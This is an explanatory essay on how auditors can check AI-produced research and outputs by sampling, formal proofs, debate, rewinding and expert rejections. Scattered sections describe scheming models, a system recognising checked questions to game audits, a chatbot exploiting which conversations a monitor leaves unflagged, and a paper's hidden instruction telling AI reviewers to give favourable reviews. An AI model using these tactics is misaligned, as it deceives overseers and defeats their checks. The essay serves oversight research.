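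### When one wrong step spoils the result

A 500-step proof with one wrong step has 99.8% of its steps right, but it may prove nothing. An auditor who checks 50 random steps has a 10% chance of finding the mistake, and would have to check 475 for a 95% chance. Small error rates also add up over a long proof. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, about 61% of 500-step proofs have no errors, but if the chance is 99%, fewer than 1% do.

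The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 failed in this way, since a single sign error invalidated all three. Retraction Watch reports that the company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that the error had spread and suspected that more would turn up.

Auditors can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a larger unit, such as a whole manuscript together with every result it relies on. That works when there are hundreds of manuscripts, but a company that has reached one conclusion, such as "this model is safe to release", has no population to sample from.

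*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a conclusion of this kind, an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. In the plan the paper considers, AI agents do a growing share of safety research, and people or agents combine the results into this one estimate. The estimate can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct, because the papers may share an assumption.

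Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability of scheming, and each of ten papers cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is still a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and are worthless, the probability is about 1 in 40. A reviewer who checked the papers one by one might find no mistake in any of them. Bowkis and colleagues add that selecting a few key papers would make them easier to combine, but if an agent makes the selection, everyone has to trust its choice.

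### Testing whether people understand the whole

The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose use a much larger unit, which they call a contribution. A contribution might be a finished experiment with its conclusions, or a change to the way a company trains its models, even if hundreds of AI agents did the work. Independent auditors question the people responsible in a meeting like a thesis defence, and those people are not allowed to use AI to produce their answers. If nobody can explain an important part, work on the contribution and any release that depends on it stop until somebody can.

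This partly repairs the premise that the output divides into units, because the auditors also ask how the parts fit together. They can then estimate how widespread the problem is by auditing a random sample of contributions. If people fail to understand a quarter of the contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If people fail to understand 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

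A result with no failures is less reassuring than those figures suggest, because 17 passes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures on up to 16% of contributions. Audits of this size can detect a general loss of understanding but are unlikely to catch one misunderstood component.

The proposal also requires auditors who are as skilled as the researchers and independent of the company. It assumes that people who understand a piece of work will notice what is wrong with it. This is doubtful for the ten papers with a shared assumption, since their authors could probably explain every detail.

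The available evidence is about whether such audits are needed, not whether they work. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Cleaner or more repetitive code could account for some of the decline, so the decline suggests but does not prove that people are reading less carefully. Nobody has yet piloted the audits at a leading AI company.

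### Proofs that a computer checks in full

A formal proof makes sampling unnecessary because a computer can check every step. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. No person could referee a proof that long, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

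Four checks support the certificate. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one of these checkers checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

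The checkers can catch a single wrong step among 17 million lines, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote them. People instead have to assume that the checkers are sound and that the formal statement means what they think it means. The statement was easy to get right here because the Riemann hypothesis is short and mathematicians had already formalised it. For many of the OpenAI manuscripts, the code proved something other than the main theorem. Nobody has a formal statement of what it means for a research programme to be well designed or for a model to be honest, so this method cannot replace human judgement on such questions.

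### Spot checks on work that tolerates some errors

Other protocols keep human judgement but use very little of it. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, such as a person, decides between them. Debate assumes that the models are equally capable and that one of them argues for the truth.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents a method that needs only one model, which may be dishonest. The method treats a task as a long computation that repeatedly requires judgements, for example whether each passage of a legal contract is correct. The model gives a claimed answer to every such question and then proves mathematically that its conclusion follows from those answers. The checker compares a few of the answers with real human judgements.

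Earlier work had shown that no such method can be efficient for every task. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify every answer. The protocol therefore works only for *robust* tasks, whose conclusion stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. If a conclusion can be false only when more than 5% of the answers are wrong, sixty random checks have a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion. For robust tasks, then, the accuracy of the units bounds the accuracy of the whole, as the original argument requires.

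It is an open question whether real tasks are robust, though a 500-step proof isn't robust at all. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest building in redundancy by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote of several people, but that would not remove correlated errors.

### A draw that the system cannot predict

If 1% of a million answers are wrong, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That chance is the same whether the errors are scattered across all topics or all concern the one topic where a wrong answer would do most harm. As long as every answer is equally likely to be checked and the AI system cannot predict which ones will be, it can lower its chance of detection only by making fewer errors, not by choosing where to make them.

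A stratified draw gives units different chances of being reviewed, and a system that knows the design could exploit that. In the million-unit example, reviewers following Neyman's rule check one in 82 flagged units and one in 1,274 unflagged units. They would find, on average, about 12 of a thousand additional errors among the flagged units but 0.8 of a thousand among the unflagged. A chatbot that could tell which of its conversations the monitor would leave unflagged could misbehave in those. The auditor's estimate would still be right on average, because design-based inference relies only on the known chances of selection, but it would be much less precise than planned.

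A system that can predict which questions will be checked distorts the audit far more. If a system gets 10% of its answers wrong but recognises four out of five checked questions in advance and answers those correctly, the auditor will measure an error rate of about 2%. With 1,000 checks the margin is ±0.9 percentage points, so the interval lies far below the true rate of 10%.

Specially prepared tests run this risk because they can contain clues. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that saves a test as scheming_test.py, a file name from which the model under test can learn what the researchers are looking for. Sampling from a log of real work is safer, provided the system cannot access the log, because it has already acted and cannot change what it did. Comprehension audits apply the same principle to people, who learn only shortly before the meeting that the auditors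 have chosen their work and so have little time to cram.

A log doesn't help when the auditor has to question the model, because the model can adjust each answer to the earlier questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) solve this by having the auditor save a copy of the model's state, ask one question, and restore the saved state before asking the next. An auditor can do this with a computer program but not with a person. Because no answer can depend on the other questions, the model can do no better than if it had fixed all its answers before the auditor chose any questions.

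The protocol was tested on a simple task, deciding whether an image shows a particular handwritten digit. A small classifier, standing in for a human judge, classified many partial views of the image, and the majority result was the answer. The largest runs had about 67 million views, yet the checker ran the classifier only about 76 times and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result.

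So few checks were enough because the votes were lopsided. By the usual rule for a sample without errors, 76 checks give that much assurance only if reversing the outcome would require changing about 30% of the votes. If changing 0.1% could reverse it, the checker would need nearly 28,000 checks. Producing the proof also took the prover about 60 times as long as the original computation. That may be acceptable if computing is cheap and each check needs an hour of an expert's time.

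Rewinding the model to a saved state makes the draw unpredictable again, but only for robust tasks and only if the model has no memory outside that state. An agent that can write to a file or send a message has such a memory, unless the checker restores that too.

### Answers that reviewers cannot judge

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to do worst on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. Scientists often correct such misjudgements later, when new experiments contradict them. But a company that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

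Training can make the problem worse because it removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 80 of them obviously and 20 persuasively, and reviewers catch only the obvious ones. Training the model on their ratings then eliminates 76 of the obvious errors and none of the persuasive ones, so the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 83%.

| | Before training | After training |
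|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 4 |
| Persuasive errors | 20 | 20 |
| Error rate that reviewers measure | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| True error rate | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 17% |

The model has improved, but by much less than the reviewers think. Correcting the new rate with the old detection rate of 80% would raise it only to 0.5%. The auditor would have to remeasure the reviewers' accuracy after every round of training, using a better source of truth, which doesn't exist for the hardest tasks.

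Automated research has so far succeeded mainly where this difficulty is small. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten types of misbehaviour, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated tools, but says the results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

AI can also help the reviewers. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in shopping chatbots, with and without help from three AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, another pointed out possible failures and the third drafted the report. With this help, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of them.

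Those percentages describe deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often ordinary shoppers run into trouble. A better search for failures is still useful, but it doesn't show that people judged the failures more accurately. Participants often accepted the agent's assessments and drafts with little change. In a sample audit, this would undo the blinding that keeps reviewers from copying a machine's mistakes. AI-assisted review therefore restores the premise about reviewers only if the assistant is accurate and doesn't share the audited system's blind spots. Practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues also wanted to evaluate the assisting agents.

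Authors can manipulate an AI reviewer directly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper in which somebody had hidden an instruction for any AI that read it to write a balanced but ultimately favourable review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, so a human reader would probably never have seen it. The publisher retracted the paper.

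### Experts who can each rule out one answer

Some tasks are too broad for any single expert. A cardiologist, for example, may be certain that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions on which each option belongs to a different specialist. For every question, the auditor picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A yes settles the question. A no rules out one option, and the auditor notes whether the AI had chosen it. The accuracy then follows from the questions that received a no:

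**accuracy = (options − 1) × share of AI answers that avoid the rejected option − (options − 2)**

With four options, a wrong AI answer matches the rejected option one time in three, because the auditor chose the specialist at random. If the AI picked the rejected option on 10% of the questions, about 30% of its answers must be wrong. The formula also gives an accuracy of 70% (3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70).

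A rejection carries less information than a full answer, so the auditor needs more rejections than full answers, by a factor of one plus (options − 2) ÷ accuracy. This factor is about 3.9 for an AI that is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, and 71 for one that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

The table shows tests on three benchmarks with known answers. Each estimate uses 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA, and is an average over three runs. The typical standard error of one run is in brackets.

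| Benchmark | Accuracy on all questions | Estimate from full answers | Estimate from rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) |
| MedQA-USMLE | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) |
| GPQA | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) |

The estimates from rejections are centred close to the true value but vary two to three times as much. Yin and colleagues also combine the two kinds of label, which gives a smaller error than either kind alone. However, they generated the rejections from the known answers, so these tests confirm the mathematics but do not show how reliable real specialists would be.

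The method replaces the assumption that one reviewer can judge a whole unit with three narrower ones: the task has a fixed list of options that includes the right one, specialists are reliable when they reject an option, and the auditor chooses the specialists at random. A coordinator can easily break the last assumption by sending each question to the specialist who seems most relevant. The rejected option will then more often be a tempting wrong answer. If it matches the AI's wrong answers half the time instead of a third of the time, a true accuracy of 70% will look like 55%.

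Some open-ended problems also fit this form. When a large online service breaks down, its components are a list of possible sources of the fault, and the engineers for each one can often rule it out. A new mathematical proof or research plan has no such list of options.

### One catastrophe in a million

Suppose that one of a million actions by an AI agent is catastrophic. An auditor who checks 5,000 actions at random has a 0.5% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 950,000. Even if all 5,000 checks are clean, the 95% upper confidence bound is still about 600 catastrophic actions in the million.

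The estimate of the total harm is still correct on average, but no single audit comes close to the true total. Suppose that 1% of the actions contain a minor error costing $10, and that the catastrophe costs $1 billion, so the true total is just over $1 billion. In 199 audits out of 200, the auditor misses the catastrophe and estimates the harm at about $100,000. In the other one, the auditor counts the catastrophe 200 times and estimates the harm at about $200 billion.

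Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, separates the cases where averages are enough from those where they are not. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then train the system on the decisions it actually makes and correct bad behaviour as it appears. The goal is to limit how much worse the system does than a well-behaved one:

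**total shortfall ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T**

Here ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. With a hundred times as many decisions, the bound on the shortfall grows only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the bound is useless. The bound has also been proved only for kinds of learning simpler than neural networks, and Christiano's argument for neural networks is informal.

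Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world where every large change has to happen in thousands of small pieces. Things could still go badly wrong there if people understood none of the pieces. This is again the problem of reviewers who cannot judge what they see.

To look for rare catastrophes, auditors can give suspicious units a higher chance of selection, as they do when looking for omissions in a large stratum. This helps only if the catastrophic unit looks suspicious. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid sampling by using a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. A principle behind the research is that such an estimate should be at least as good as one from random samples. If a catastrophe occurred in one case in a million, the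 estimate would have to be as good as one from a sample of millions of cases. ARC has not yet shown that this works for the models in use today.

A developer can screen every action or require approval for irreversible ones. A random sample is useful for measuring how often the screen misses ordinary violations, but it cannot show that the screen would stop the action that matters most.

### Systems that change faster than the audit

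An audit of March's conversations applies to the system that produced them. If the developer replaces that system in April, the result applies to the new version only assuming the two behave alike. An auditor who spreads 1,000 checks evenly over ten versions has 100 for each. The standard error for each version is then about three times as large as it would be with all 1,000 checks on that version. If the auditor finds no errors in a version's sample, the upper bound on its error rate is 3% instead of 0.3%.

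If a rule required an audit only at public release, the first audit would also come too late. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and that recent incidents involved models the public had never seen.

Further training can undo a good result, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did not test whether its improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The result is an even weaker guide to the next model if that model is much more capable. According to Bowkis and colleagues, researchers can currently test safety methods reliably only on models that are weaker than people and whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot.

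Continuous sampling is a partial remedy. The auditor samples each day's output, and the developer retrains the system when it starts to err. Christiano's argument depends on this process, where k measures the delay before the correction. This adds the assumption that the system cannot do irreversible harm or interfere with its own training before the developer corrects it.

Protocols that check a particular result rather than measure the system's general reliability depend much less on which version of the system is in use. For example, a formal proof stays valid after the developer retires the model that wrote it.
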